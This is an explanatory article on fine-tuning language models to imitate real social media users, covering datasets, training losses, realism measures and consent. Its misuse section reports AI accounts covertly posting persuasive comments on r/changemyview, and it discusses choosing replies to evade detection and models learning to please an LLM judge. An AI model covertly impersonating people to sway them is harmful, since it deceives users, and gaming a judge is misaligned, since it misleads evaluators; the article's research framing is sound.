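# Training simulated users to behave like the real users of a platform: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and tests of realism

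## What is a simulated platform user, and why train one instead of prompting it?

A simulated user is a language model that stands in for a person on a social media platform. It receives a profile of the person or a sample of their earlier activity, together with a post, and returns what that person would do: reply, like, repost, follow or nothing. Researchers use simulated users to study platforms such as X (formerly Twitter), Reddit and Bluesky without experimenting on the people there. At first they only gave the model written instructions. Since 2024 several groups have also trained models on platform records, meaning real users' posts, replies, likes, reposts and follows.

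*Fine-grained User Behavior Simulation on Social Media* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) includes one such record, from a Twitter account named "celebrities". Its self-description reads "Welcome to your 15 seconds of fame!" and its listed interests include a food app. On 6 August 2020 the account posted a string of hashtags about the presidential election. Eight days later it liked a tweet about a leader who pushes risky ideas forward, and it retweeted the same sentence three minutes later.

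Suppose the next item in this account's feed is a post about a presidential debate. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of X and the Chinese platform Weibo. Its prompt would give the model the topic, the latest news, a summary of what the user remembers, the post itself and whether the user already follows its author. It would then list the possible actions, such as doing nothing, writing a post, retweeting or following. The model must answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can read, and it may choose several actions at once, for instance a retweet with a comment and a follow. The simulator then carries out the chosen actions. The retweet reaches other agents in the next round, and the new follow changes what "celebrities" will see.

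The actions a simulated user can choose from depend on what the records contain. In *PsyMemBehav*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ask the model to pick a post or comment from a thread and then to comment on it, like it or repost it. The model cannot choose to do nothing, because their logs from Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter record only the times a user did something. Since these logs don't distinguish a thread the user read and ignored from one the user never saw, an agent trained on them can learn how a person engages but not how often.

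### What simulated users are for

The most practical use of simulated users is to test a change to a platform before it reaches real people. Companies normally run an A/B test, in which some users get the new feed, others keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups. Huang and colleagues object that this reveals a harmful policy only after it has reached people, that feedback is slow, and that some of the damage may be irreversible. Their simulator lets an operator change which posts the feed recommends, or how widely certain users' posts spread, and watch the effect on a simulated population.

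Simulated users can also be used to study opinion dynamics, or how views spread and harden in a group. In *OASIS*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated the spread of 198 real posts, each involving 100 to 700 users, from two collections of Twitter rumours. They also looked for group polarisation and for the herd effect, the tendency to like what others have already liked.

Simulated users also help to test other software. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists simulated customers for AI agents that use tools, simulated patients for clinical training and simulated learners for educational programs. If the simulated customer is more patient and clearer than real customers, the software will pass an easier test than real customers would give it.

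These uses need different levels of accuracy. Someone designing a new forum may only want to see what could go wrong. Comparing two feed algorithms requires much more accuracy, because the agents must respond to the difference between the algorithms roughly as people would.

### What prompting does and what training changes

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8 per cent to "participants", 6 per cent to "women" and 5 per cent to "men", with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same input can produce a reply on one run and only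 a like on the next.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than following requests, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. To make an instruction-tuned model, such as a chat assistant, developers train the base model further on examples of requests with good answers, and then on human judgements of which answers are better.

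A prompt is the text that a model receives before it starts to write. A prompt with a persona description might state that the user is a conservative voter who writes short, sarcastic replies. This makes sarcastic words more likely in that one answer but doesn't change the model's weights. The model fills in the rest of the persona from what it learned about conservative voters in general. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, call this practice "naive prompting" and point out that researchers seldom check the resulting persona against real people. A prompt can also include a user's history, which in their experiments was up to 30 earlier posts and replies, and the model has to infer the person's habits from it.

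Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, here platform records. This changes the model's weights, so the shift in probabilities persists whatever the next prompt contains. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing power, so most researchers in this field use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights alone and train a small correction to them. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers. For a table with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 4 million numbers. LoRA instead learns two thin tables, for example 2,000 by 64 and 64 by 2,000, and adds their product to the original. These two tables hold 256,000 numbers, about 6 per cent as many. The narrow dimension, here 64, is called the rank. Huang and colleagues use the same rank on a model with 3 billion weights.

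Anyone who trains a model this way must use some records as training data, to adjust the model's weights, and hold back others as test data, to measure how well it predicts records it has not seen. Without this separation, a model could score well by memorising. Schwager and colleagues split the data by person. For each of three languages, they train on 3,800 users and test on 650 others, so the model cannot learn a test user's habits during training.

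### Why a prompted assistant makes a poor user

Prompting costs little and needs no user records, so the case for training depends on prompting's faults. The usual complaint is that assistants prompted to act as platform users are too agreeable, too wordy and too similar to one another.

Zhang and colleagues show the first fault in a thread where people found the timing of an event suspicious. The real user agreed that it looked odd but thought it might be "just production timing". Prompted with the same thread, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the explanation "way too convenient", and Qwen3.7-Max speculated about legal threats. The researchers also continued one real thread with several simulated users. Of the actual comments in that thread, 83 per cent were neutral and 8.5 per cent supported the central claim. Five prompted commercial and open models took sides more often, mostly in agreement,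 with 31 to 48 per cent of each model's comments supporting the claim and 6 to 21 per cent opposing it. These figures come from a single thread, which the researchers chose as representative, but other studies report similar problems. Yang and colleagues found their prompted agents more prone to the herd effect than humans, and Barolo cites several studies in which simulated discussions drifted towards consensus on subjects where real platforms are known for conflict.

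The wordiness is easier to measure. Schwager and colleagues gave three open models of about 8 billion weights a short biography and a history of each user, then compared the lengths of the predicted and real replies. Before fine-tuning, the English replies were 11 to 62 per cent too long. In Luxembourgish, a language with little training text, two of the three models wrote more than twice as much as the real users. After fine-tuning, the English replies were within 7 per cent of the real length.

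Zhou and colleagues trace these faults to the training that makes an assistant helpful. People who rate answers prefer complete and pleasant ones, so training on their ratings makes such answers more likely and everything else less likely, including the curt, rude and off-topic remarks that fill a comment section. Developers can prompt a model to be rude, but Zhou and colleagues think prompting alone does not close the gap, especially for behaviour the model has been trained to avoid. They therefore start from a base model. Most of the other agents here start from an instruction-tuned model, so fine-tuning has to undo some of the earlier training. The choice between the two is still partly a matter of judgement. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a study of design choices in such simulations, also prefers base models for the sake of variety, but describes the evidence that instruction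 tuning reduces variety as limited. A base model would not solve every problem either, because any language model tends to produce what was common in its training text. Barolo gives this as a separate reason why simulated members of a social group resemble each other more than real members do.

### From prompted agents to fitted ones

The early simulators were not meant to predict what real people would do. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) aimed to help people design online communities, and explicitly did not aim to forecast what would happen in them. A designer wrote down the goal and rules of a new subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit) and described about ten example members. GPT-3, a language model of the time, expanded these into a thousand members, including trolls, and wrote their posts and replies. If the designer added a rule or stepped into a thread as a moderator,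 the system generated the conversation again. To test plausibility, the researchers recreated 50 subreddits that were newer than GPT-3 and showed participants pairs of real and generated conversations. Participants mistook the generated conversation for the real one in 41 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

*Generative Agents* (2023) placed 25 agents in a small simulated town. Each agent kept a written record of its experiences, periodically condensed it into more general reflections, and used both to plan its day. Here too the aim was believable behaviour, which is a weaker standard than accurate behaviour because a reply can be believable even if the person being simulated would never write it.

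Yang and colleagues extended the method to platform scale with a simulator that handles up to a million agents. Agents can choose from 21 actions, including doing nothing. A recommendation system selects which posts each agent sees, and a timetable activates agents at the hours when their real counterparts tend to be active. The network and the posts could come from real data, but the agents' decisions still came from a prompted model.

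Researchers began fitting the decisions themselves to platform records at about the same time. In December 2024 Li and colleagues released 78,600 multiple-choice questions drawn from the histories of 1,866 users of Twitter, Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Each question was about the target, type or content of a recorded action. They fine-tuned two open models on these questions with LoRA and tested them on users who were not in the training data. More work of this kind followed in 2025. BluePrint, a set of social media records, came out that year, and *The Silicon Society Cookbook* later trained its agents on it.

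Huang and colleagues, who presented their simulator in April 2026, therefore claim too much when they conclude that they are the first to adapt language models to social agents by training instead of prompting. In their list of contributions, they claim more narrowly to be the first to combine supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation for this purpose, and the earlier work on platform records described above does not contradict this. Others have since combined the two methods. Zhang and colleagues apply them to records from three platforms. Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, instead take their preferences from 57,000 human annotations of the intermediate steps agents take to reach a decision.

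Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a user's profile and a situation from the records, and raises the probability of the response that user gave. The same procedure is used to turn a base model into an assistant, but here the training examples are platform users' behaviour instead of helpful answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same situation, one chosen and one rejected. In the simplest design, the chosen response is what the real user did. A model generates the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and measures the change against a fixed copy of the model, usually saved after SFT.

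Both training stages fit the agent to past behaviour, but people who want simulated users mostly want to know how users would behave in situations that have not yet occurred. Huang and colleagues trained their agents on Twitter records from July to September 2020, then exposed them to news from June 2022, when the US Supreme Court overturned the right to abortion, and to a recommendation policy the researchers had designed. A prompted model, by contrast, has not been fitted to a particular platform's past, and Park and colleagues could change a community's rules simply by rewriting them in the prompt. A fitted agent may have learned how people respond to posts in general, or only how some people responded to one summer's posts under the feed they had then, so its fit to past records may not carry over to new people, times, topics and rules.

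## How can one tell whether a simulated user behaves like a real one?

Suppose a city announces that a new tram line will open in 2029, and a real user replies "lol no way this ever gets built". A simulated user replies to the same post with "lol no way this ever gets cancelled". The two replies mean opposite things, but because they differ by only one word, the simulated reply would score nearly full marks on some of the usual measures.

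### Comparing a reply with the recorded one

The simplest measures count the words that the simulated and real replies share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and in the tram example six of the seven match, which gives 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, also counts runs of two, three and four words. For each length, it takes the share of runs in the simulated reply that also occur in the real one (6 of 7 single words, 5 of 6 pairs, 4 of 5 triples and 3 of 4 runs of four). It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the score if the simulated reply is shorter than the real one. The simulated tram reply scores 0.81. The reply "they'll cancel it like they did the last one" would score 0 on both measures, although it expresses the real user's view.

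People rarely phrase a thought predictably, so even good agents get low BLEU scores. The scores also depend heavily on the test data. Schwager and colleagues obtained a best English score of 0.083. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, reported 0.239 for a smaller fine-tuned model, also on English replies from X. But they kept only the most active users and dropped texts under 32 characters, so we can't tell from the two scores which agent is better.

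The length ratio divides the length of the generated text by that of the real text. The tram reply scores a perfect 1.0. The ratio can show that an assistant is too wordy, but it shows little else. When Schwager and colleagues fine-tuned a model without giving it any information about the individual user, its replies still had a length ratio of 1.000. An average can also hide errors, because replies that are too long offset replies that are too short.

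Embedding similarity is meant to measure how close two texts are in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of vectors a and b is a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Some researchers instead report the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

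One of Schwager and colleagues' examples is a post about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user replied "Story of my life". Before fine-tuning, the model wrote "That is annoying", at a distance of 0.22 from the real reply. After fine-tuning, it wrote "You should be grateful you have a job", at a distance of 0.58. The measure works as intended here, but embedding models also respond to topic and wording, so they would probably place the two tram replies close together.

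These measures can move in opposite directions. In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning the model Ministral brought its length ratio from 2.98 to 1.08 and raised BLEU from 0.003 to 0.010, but the embedding distance also grew, from 0.583 to 0.597. Schwager and colleagues found the same decline in semantic similarity with an embedding model built for Luxembourgish, and concluded that the fine-tuned models had learned the form of the comments but not their content. All of these measures also compare the output only with the recorded reply, though the same person could have written many others.

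### Scoring actions

Action accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent picks the action the real user took. The simulated tram user gets full marks because it and the real user both replied, regardless of what each wrote.

Accuracy misleads most when one action is far more common than the rest. If a user likes 5 of 100 posts and ignores the others, an agent that never likes anything is right 95 per cent of the time. An agent that likes 10 posts, including 3 of the right ones, is right only 91 per cent of the time, although it has learned something about the user's taste. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, which combines precision (3 of the agent's 10 likes were correct) with recall (it found 3 of the 5 real likes). F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, which gives this agent 0.4 and the agent that never likes anything 0.

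Scores still depend on the choice of test cases. Münker and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a user would reply to a post and reached an F1 of 0.98 in English and 0.70 in German. They used equal numbers of replies and non-replies, which makes prediction much easier than in a real feed. They also counted every post without a recorded reply as one the user had chosen to ignore, and reported the training run that did best on the test data. The English score is therefore probably too high.

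Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, tested prompted models on three months of logs from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. On yes-or-no actions such as liking and sharing, most models had an F1 of at most 0.4. The models consistently overestimated how often people act, and their simulated users were much less distinct from one another than the real users were.

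### Telling simulated text from real text

Detectability is how easily simulated texts can be told apart from real ones, and measuring it does not require a simulated reply to match a single recorded one. Researchers mix simulated texts with an equal number of real ones, train a classifier on part of the mixture and test it on the rest. An accuracy of 50 per cent means the classifier does no better than guessing. A classifier can find differences nobody thought to look for, but some of these have nothing to do with behaviour. If real records store times to the second and the simulator rounds them to the minute, the classifier can separate the two by their timestamps alone.

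*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026), a toolkit for testing simulated users of search engines, adds two checks against this. One classifier uses only information about which data fields are present, and another trains on randomly shuffled labels. If either does noticeably better than chance, the toolkit discards the result.

Even a sound detectability score may not predict whether a simulator is useful. Zerhoudi used simulated searchers to rank ten artificial search systems and compared the order with one based on relevance judgements. On one collection, a simulator that clicked by position alone was harder to detect than one designed to click like a language model. Yet its ranking had an agreement score of −0.07 with the relevance-based order, where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.96 for the easily detected simulator. Over 48 runs, detectability had almost no correlation with ranking quality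 (0.09). These runs covered only four simulators, none of them an actual language model, so they show that detectability can fail to predict ranking quality, but not how often it does so on social media.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores texts against written criteria, and its scores are only as good as those criteria. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes a judge that rates brevity, informality and the pacing of information from 1 to 5. It gave 998 real chatbot users' messages an average of 4.07 and GPT-5's attempts to reconstruct them an average of 2.94. The gap is clear, but a curt and sloppy message would score well whatever its content.

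Judges can also disagree with one another. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, found so little agreement among three judges that they warned against relying heavily on their own results. As a precaution, *MirrorBench* (2026) also has the judge compare human text with human text and simulated text with simulated text. Another precaution is to check the judge against people, as Zhang and colleagues did for PsyMemBehav. Such checks are especially important when the judge also supplies the training signal, since a model can learn to score well with the judge without becoming more realistic.

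Human raters often mistake simulated users for real ones. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one generated by a model. The prompt told the model to write like a typical Reddit user and gave detailed instructions on style, but assigned no persona. Participants identified the real discussion 61 per cent of the time overall, 66 per cent when GPT-4o had written the other one and 56 per cent when Llama 3 70B had. The most successful participants mostly mentioned tone and formality. Some complained of long answers, even though the researchers had told the models to match the human word counts.

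Automatic detectors usually do better than human readers. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) measured 88 per cent accuracy for two detectors, clearly above their human readers. People may also have a mistaken idea of what a human sounds like. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes live chats in which judges took GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt for the human 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected of a perfect imitation.

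### Comparing whole populations

Someone testing a feed algorithm may only need to know how the whole population will behave, not what each person will write. For this, researchers compare distributions between simulated and real users, such as the shares of likes and replies or the spread of reply lengths.

A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It averages the real distribution P and the simulated distribution Q to get a mixture M, then averages how far P and Q each lie from M:

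JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the distribution of real users' actions, P, differs from that of simulated users' actions, Q. It is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q. KL(P‖M) is the sum, over all outcomes, of P's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to M's. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. If real users ignore 90 per cent of posts and like 10 per cent, while simulated users ignore half and like half, the divergence is about 0.15.

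Such a distance can be zero even when every agent is wrong, because the totals don't change if the agents for a sports fan and a political activist swap behaviour. It also depends on which features the researcher compares. Still, distances and detectability often agree. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a simple classifier separated real users from each of 24 simulators with 91 to 99.6 per cent accuracy, and the simulators it detected most easily also tended to be furthest from real users. In Zerhoudi's tests, a distance based on how far down the results people clicked predicted ranking quality better than detectability did, with a correlation of −0.43.

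### The computational Turing test

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest comparison of these measures on social media text. It uses 20 replies from each of 250 users of X and 492 users of r/politics, a Reddit forum. For Bluesky, it uses 59 "users" from BluePrint, each of which is a cluster of similar accounts. Nine open-weight models, eight with between 4 and 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion, wrote one-sentence replies to the same messages. Some were base models and others were instruction-tuned.

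Pagan and colleagues tried five configurations, each adding something to the one before:

1. a bare request for a concise reply
2. a persona description that GPT-4o wrote from the user's earlier replies
3. ten of those replies as examples of style
4. relevant material retrieved from the user's earlier posts
5. fine-tuning on the training set, using small adapters

To measure how easily generated replies could be detected, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on equal numbers of generated replies and human messages. They used cosine similarity to measure how close each generated reply was in meaning to the real one. To find out which features distinguished generated text from human text, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on interpretable features such as word count, emojis and toxicity.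 They also compared how often real and generated texts used words from 194 topical and emotional categories.

When models were given persona descriptions, BERT distinguished simulated replies from real ones with at least 85 per cent accuracy for every model on every platform. The best configuration for each model usually lowered that accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and by 15 to 20 at most. Base models were the hardest to detect, with BERT's accuracy at roughly 75 to 85 per cent. The 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than the small ones. Among the platforms, simulated replies on X were the hardest to tell from real ones.

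Persona descriptions made almost no difference to detection accuracy, and sometimes made replies slightly easier to detect. Style examples lowered accuracy by about 2 to 6 points and retrieved material by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning made several instruction-tuned models harder to detect, but made some models, especially base models, much easier to detect.

The clues that identified simulated users changed as the prompts improved. On X, hashtags and emojis mattered less in the best configurations, and average word length became the strongest clue on all three platforms. Toxicity remained a clue throughout and became relatively more important on X and Reddit. This does not show that the gap in toxicity grew, because a feature can rise in the ranking when others become less important. Differences in emotional language also persisted, in positive emotion on Bluesky and X and in negative emotion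 on Reddit.

The models were told to write single sentences, while the people whose messages were in the classifier's data had no such limit, so BERT may have detected the effect of this instruction as well as differences in style. Word count was indeed among the stronger clues on Bluesky and Reddit. The models also lacked the full conversation that the real users had seen, which Pagan and colleagues give as a likely reason for the low similarity in meaning.

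Pagan and colleagues tested fine-tuning only with prompts that already held a persona, ten examples and retrieved posts, which further limits their finding. Schwager and colleagues' results suggest that a detailed prompt supplies much of what fine-tuning would otherwise add. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B cut the embedding distance from 0.615 to 0.418 when the prompt held no information about the user, but only from 0.420 to 0.397 when it included a biography and a history.

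In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) also provide direct evidence that fine-tuning with a lighter prompt can make replies harder to detect. They gave a model only three earlier exchanges, trained it on 5,000 examples, and had a classifier sort texts into human, prompted and fine-tuned. When the classifier's average F1 on English replies was at its best, it scored 0.80 on prompted text and 0.64 on fine-tuned text. They tested only one model, and F1 scores from a three-way test are not directly comparable with BERT's accuracy. Even so, Pagan and colleagues' results are better evidence against adding fine-tuning to an already detailed prompt than against fine-tuning in general.

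### Does sounding human come at the cost of meaning?

Pagan and colleagues found that the configurations hardest to detect were also further from what the real users had said. On Reddit, for example, median similarity fell from 0.25 with a persona prompt to 0.20 with the best configurations.

Each model wrote 20 candidate replies to every message, and the researchers selected one using each of two methods. The first chose the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply. The second chose the candidate that a random forest classifier gave the highest probability of being human-written.

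| Median similarity to the real reply | Persona prompt, no selection | Chosen for meaning | Chosen to escape detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Choosing candidate replies to escape detection typically lowered BERT's accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points, though never to 50 per cent. Choosing replies that matched the real person's meaning did not reliably make them harder to detect. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and saying what the person said are competing goals.

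The evidence suggests that, within a set of candidates, how human a reply sounds is largely unrelated to how close it is to the real reply in meaning, rather than in conflict with it. The two selection methods picked the same candidate 5 to 10 per cent of the time, and two random picks from 20 would coincide 5 per cent of the time. If human-sounding replies were systematically further from the real meaning, the methods should have agreed less often than chance. Choosing replies to escape detection also left similarity at about the level of the same configurations without selection, so most of the loss came from the change of configuration. Part of the gain from choosing for meaning is guaranteed, because the method compares 20 attempts with the real reply and keeps the closest. Since it needs the real reply, it cannot be used to predict one that has not yet been written.

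Later work shows that training can improve both human-likeness and similarity to the real reply. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on real replies, then rewarded it when an LLM judge found its reply hard to distinguish from the user's own. A different judge scored the rewarded model higher on both qualities than the model that was only fine-tuned. In a test on Reddit discussions, people preferred the fine-tuned model's reply to the real one 41 per cent of the time, and the rewarded model's 50 per cent.

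Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that the two measures gave different results for other models. On Reddit, GPT-5 scored high on similarity because its long replies covered more of the real user's points, but their length also made it sound less human. Similarly, in *MIMESIS* (2026), ranking simulators by writing style gave a different order from ranking them by how well a judge could tell them from people. A single score for realism would hide such differences, so an evaluation needs at least one measure of similarity to the real user and one of how human the simulator sounds.

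### Misuse

An agent that nobody can tell from a real user would also be ideal for running fake accounts. Schwager and colleagues warn that their fine-tuned models perform well with only 5 to 10 examples of a person's writing, which anyone could copy from a public profile. Researchers at the University of Zurich have already used a fine-tuned model on unsuspecting people. From November 2024 to March 2025 they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three variants, one of which was a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. This variant was the least persuasive of the three, earning deltas for 9 per cent of its comments, compared with 17 and 18 per cent for the two prompted variants and about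 3 per cent for human commenters. The researchers report that no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written any of the comments, but this is weak evidence that the accounts were undetectable, since nobody had asked users to look. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments without authorisation, and the researchers abandoned the study after protests.

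## What does supervised fine-tuning learn from platform records?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach a simulated user only the habits that its training examples contain. Platforms store database records, each with an account number, a time, a type of action and perhaps some text. Researchers have to turn each record into a prompt and a response before a language model can learn from it, and this conversion leaves out some of what happened.

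### From a record to a training example

For the user who answered the announcement of a tram line with "lol no way this ever gets built", the prompt in a training example contains the announcement and some information about the user, such as a profile or earlier replies. The response contains the recorded action, "reply", and the text the user wrote.

Schwager and colleagues write the user's history as a chat with a chatbot, with other people's posts as the requests and the real user's replies as the chatbot's answers. The chat contains 3 to 29 such exchanges and ends with one more post, and the model has to produce the user's reply to it. This format therefore presents the user's earlier replies to the model as its own.

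Li and colleagues' dataset, FineRob, instead consists of multiple-choice questions about the target, type or text of a recorded action. To make the questions difficult, they took wrong answers from the times and communities in which the user was active, and picked ones that resembled the right answer. About 61,000 of the 78,600 questions are for training. Multiple choice makes scoring easy, but the model never has to write a reply.

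Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues (2025), in *BluePrint*, describe a much larger dataset of 6.8 million actions by 236,331 users of Bluesky. They collected it in March 2025 using keywords about Canadian politics, shortly before a federal election. To protect privacy, they model groups instead of individuals, using an algorithm to group users whose posts have similar average embeddings. The experiments divide users into 25 groups of about 9,450 on average, including one that mostly discusses sport and one that mostly criticises the US Supreme Court.

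The researchers also replaced exact times with the order of events and gave each user a new pseudonym in every thread, so neither outsiders nor a model can follow one person from thread to thread. A BluePrint prompt contains earlier posts by members of the same group instead of one user's history, and the model learns how that group tends to behave. The response is a JSON record with four yes-or-no fields (like, follow, repost and ignore) and optional text.

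### What is missing from the records

The "ignore" field is hard to fill in reliably because researchers outside the company rarely have a log of what appeared on each person's screen. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude posts that users saw without reacting, so any example of a user ignoring a post must rest on a guess. FineRob avoids this guesswork by leaving out "ignore" as an action. It has two types of action for Reddit, five for Twitter and eleven for Zhihu.

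Münker and colleagues trained their reply classifier as though every missing reply were a decision not to reply, even though the user may never have seen the post. The classifier may therefore have learned whose posts a user tends to see instead of which posts prompt the user to reply. If so, agents trained this way would skip some posts because the real user was unlikely to have seen them, even though the simulator's recommendation system already selects what each agent sees.

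Sometimes researchers also have to guess the situation a user was responding to. People follow accounts for many reasons, but the record of a follow doesn't include the reason. BluePrint treats each follow as a response to the followed account's latest post. The researchers call this a simplification, but it affects much of the data, because follows make up 52 per cent of all actions. The data include only 1,278 reposts, compared with 1.59 million likes. The researchers describe collecting posts, likes and follows, so the shortage of reposts probably reflects how the data were collected more than how users behaved. A model trained on these proportions would hardly ever repost.

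Active users dominate most of these datasets. Li and colleagues looked for people in popular communities and trending discussions, and kept those with at least 70 accessible actions. They dropped extremely active accounts, which several people might share. Münker and colleagues kept only the most active users because they needed enough examples of each. For their *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, they instead removed the most frequent 1 per cent of English repliers and 5 per cent of German ones, so that the model would learn a general style rather than memorise a few people. This dataset still needs four replies from each user. People who read every day but almost never write are missing from all these datasets, although a simulated feed would need many of them.

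Further filters remove particular kinds of behaviour. Schwager and colleagues drop exchanges with links, images or GIFs, which a text-only model cannot interpret. Münker and colleagues also exclude retweets, because they cannot tell whether the person agreed with what they shared, and texts of fewer than 32 characters, which they consider too short to express an opinion. Their filter would remove "lol no way this ever gets built", which has 31 characters. The remaining training data therefore contain none of the very short reactions that are common in real threads. The Luxembourgish comments in Schwager and colleagues' data come from the website of the broadcaster RTL, where moderators had already deleted abusive comments.

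The records can also contain posts from automated accounts, which BluePrint does not separate from human ones. In one pair of posts that the researchers used to explain their human evaluation, the supposedly human post reports a football goal and gives the home team as "Unknown". This post looks like the output of an automatic score feed.

### What consent and platform terms allow

Most of the people in these datasets never agreed to let a model imitate them. Schwager and colleagues and Münker and colleagues say they had no explicit consent, and Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that Bluesky users did not explicitly consent to research. Each group limits the possible harm differently. Münker and colleagues publish neither the data nor the fitted models from their earlier X study, while Schwager and colleagues share theirs on request for scientific use. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues publish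 anonymised records but no models, and they delete a user's records on request.

Platform terms have become stricter. X's developer terms forbid using its content to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune*, dates this clause to 4 June 2025, well after Schwager, Münker and their colleagues collected their data. On a plain reading, the clause covers even a small adapter for an open model such as Llama. Developers must also delete a post within 24 hours of a written request, which is very hard to do once a model has been trained on it. Reddit's terms forbid training on users' content without the rights holder's express permission, as The Decoder reported when the terms changed.

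On Bluesky, the dispute has been mostly about consent. 404 Media reported that a researcher published a million posts for machine learning and withdrew them within hours, after hundreds of angry replies. Bluesky later proposed a signal that users could set to refuse the use of their posts for training generative AI. According to Slashdot, the proposal is aimed at research teams as well as companies.

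### The loss, token by token

SFT works by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the model finds the recorded response unlikely. Write x for the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T for the tokens of the recorded response, and p for the probability that the model assigns to a token. The loss for one example is

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))]

Each term measures how unexpected one token was, given the prompt and the real tokens before it. A token that the model predicts with certainty adds nothing. Suppose that every word is one token and that the response to the tram announcement begins with "reply", "lol" and "no". With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the sum might look like this:

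| Recorded token | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reply | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| lol | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| no | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Total | | 5.81 | | 3.73 |

The product of the three probabilities has risen from 0.3 to 2.4 per cent, so the model is now eight times as likely to produce these tokens in a row. Most of the original loss came from "lol", because an assistant rarely begins an answer that way. Training therefore quickly makes such openings more common.

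During training, the model predicts each word from the real words the user wrote before it. In a simulation, it predicts from its own earlier words, so one odd word can make the rest of the reply less realistic.

Researchers also choose which tokens count towards the loss. For *Next Reply Prediction*, Münker and colleagues computed the loss on only the final reply. Schwager and colleagues computed it on the complete sequence, so their models also learned to predict the user's earlier replies and other people's posts.

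### Does training improve the wording more than the decision?

Suppose a response consists of one action word and thirty words of text, so the action supplies one of the 31 terms in the loss. If training raises the probability of the right action from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss falls by 0.59. If it raises the probability of each text word from 0.10 to 0.11, the loss falls by 2.86, almost five times as much.

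This suggests that SFT may improve how an agent writes more than what it decides to do, but the arithmetic alone cannot establish this. The action word has only a few possible values and appears in every example, so a model may learn to predict it quickly, while the text words differ from one reply to the next. In some formats, including that of Zhang and colleagues, likes and reposts carry no text, so the action is most of what the model has to learn from them. But these short responses still contribute few terms to the total loss when the same training batch contains long replies.

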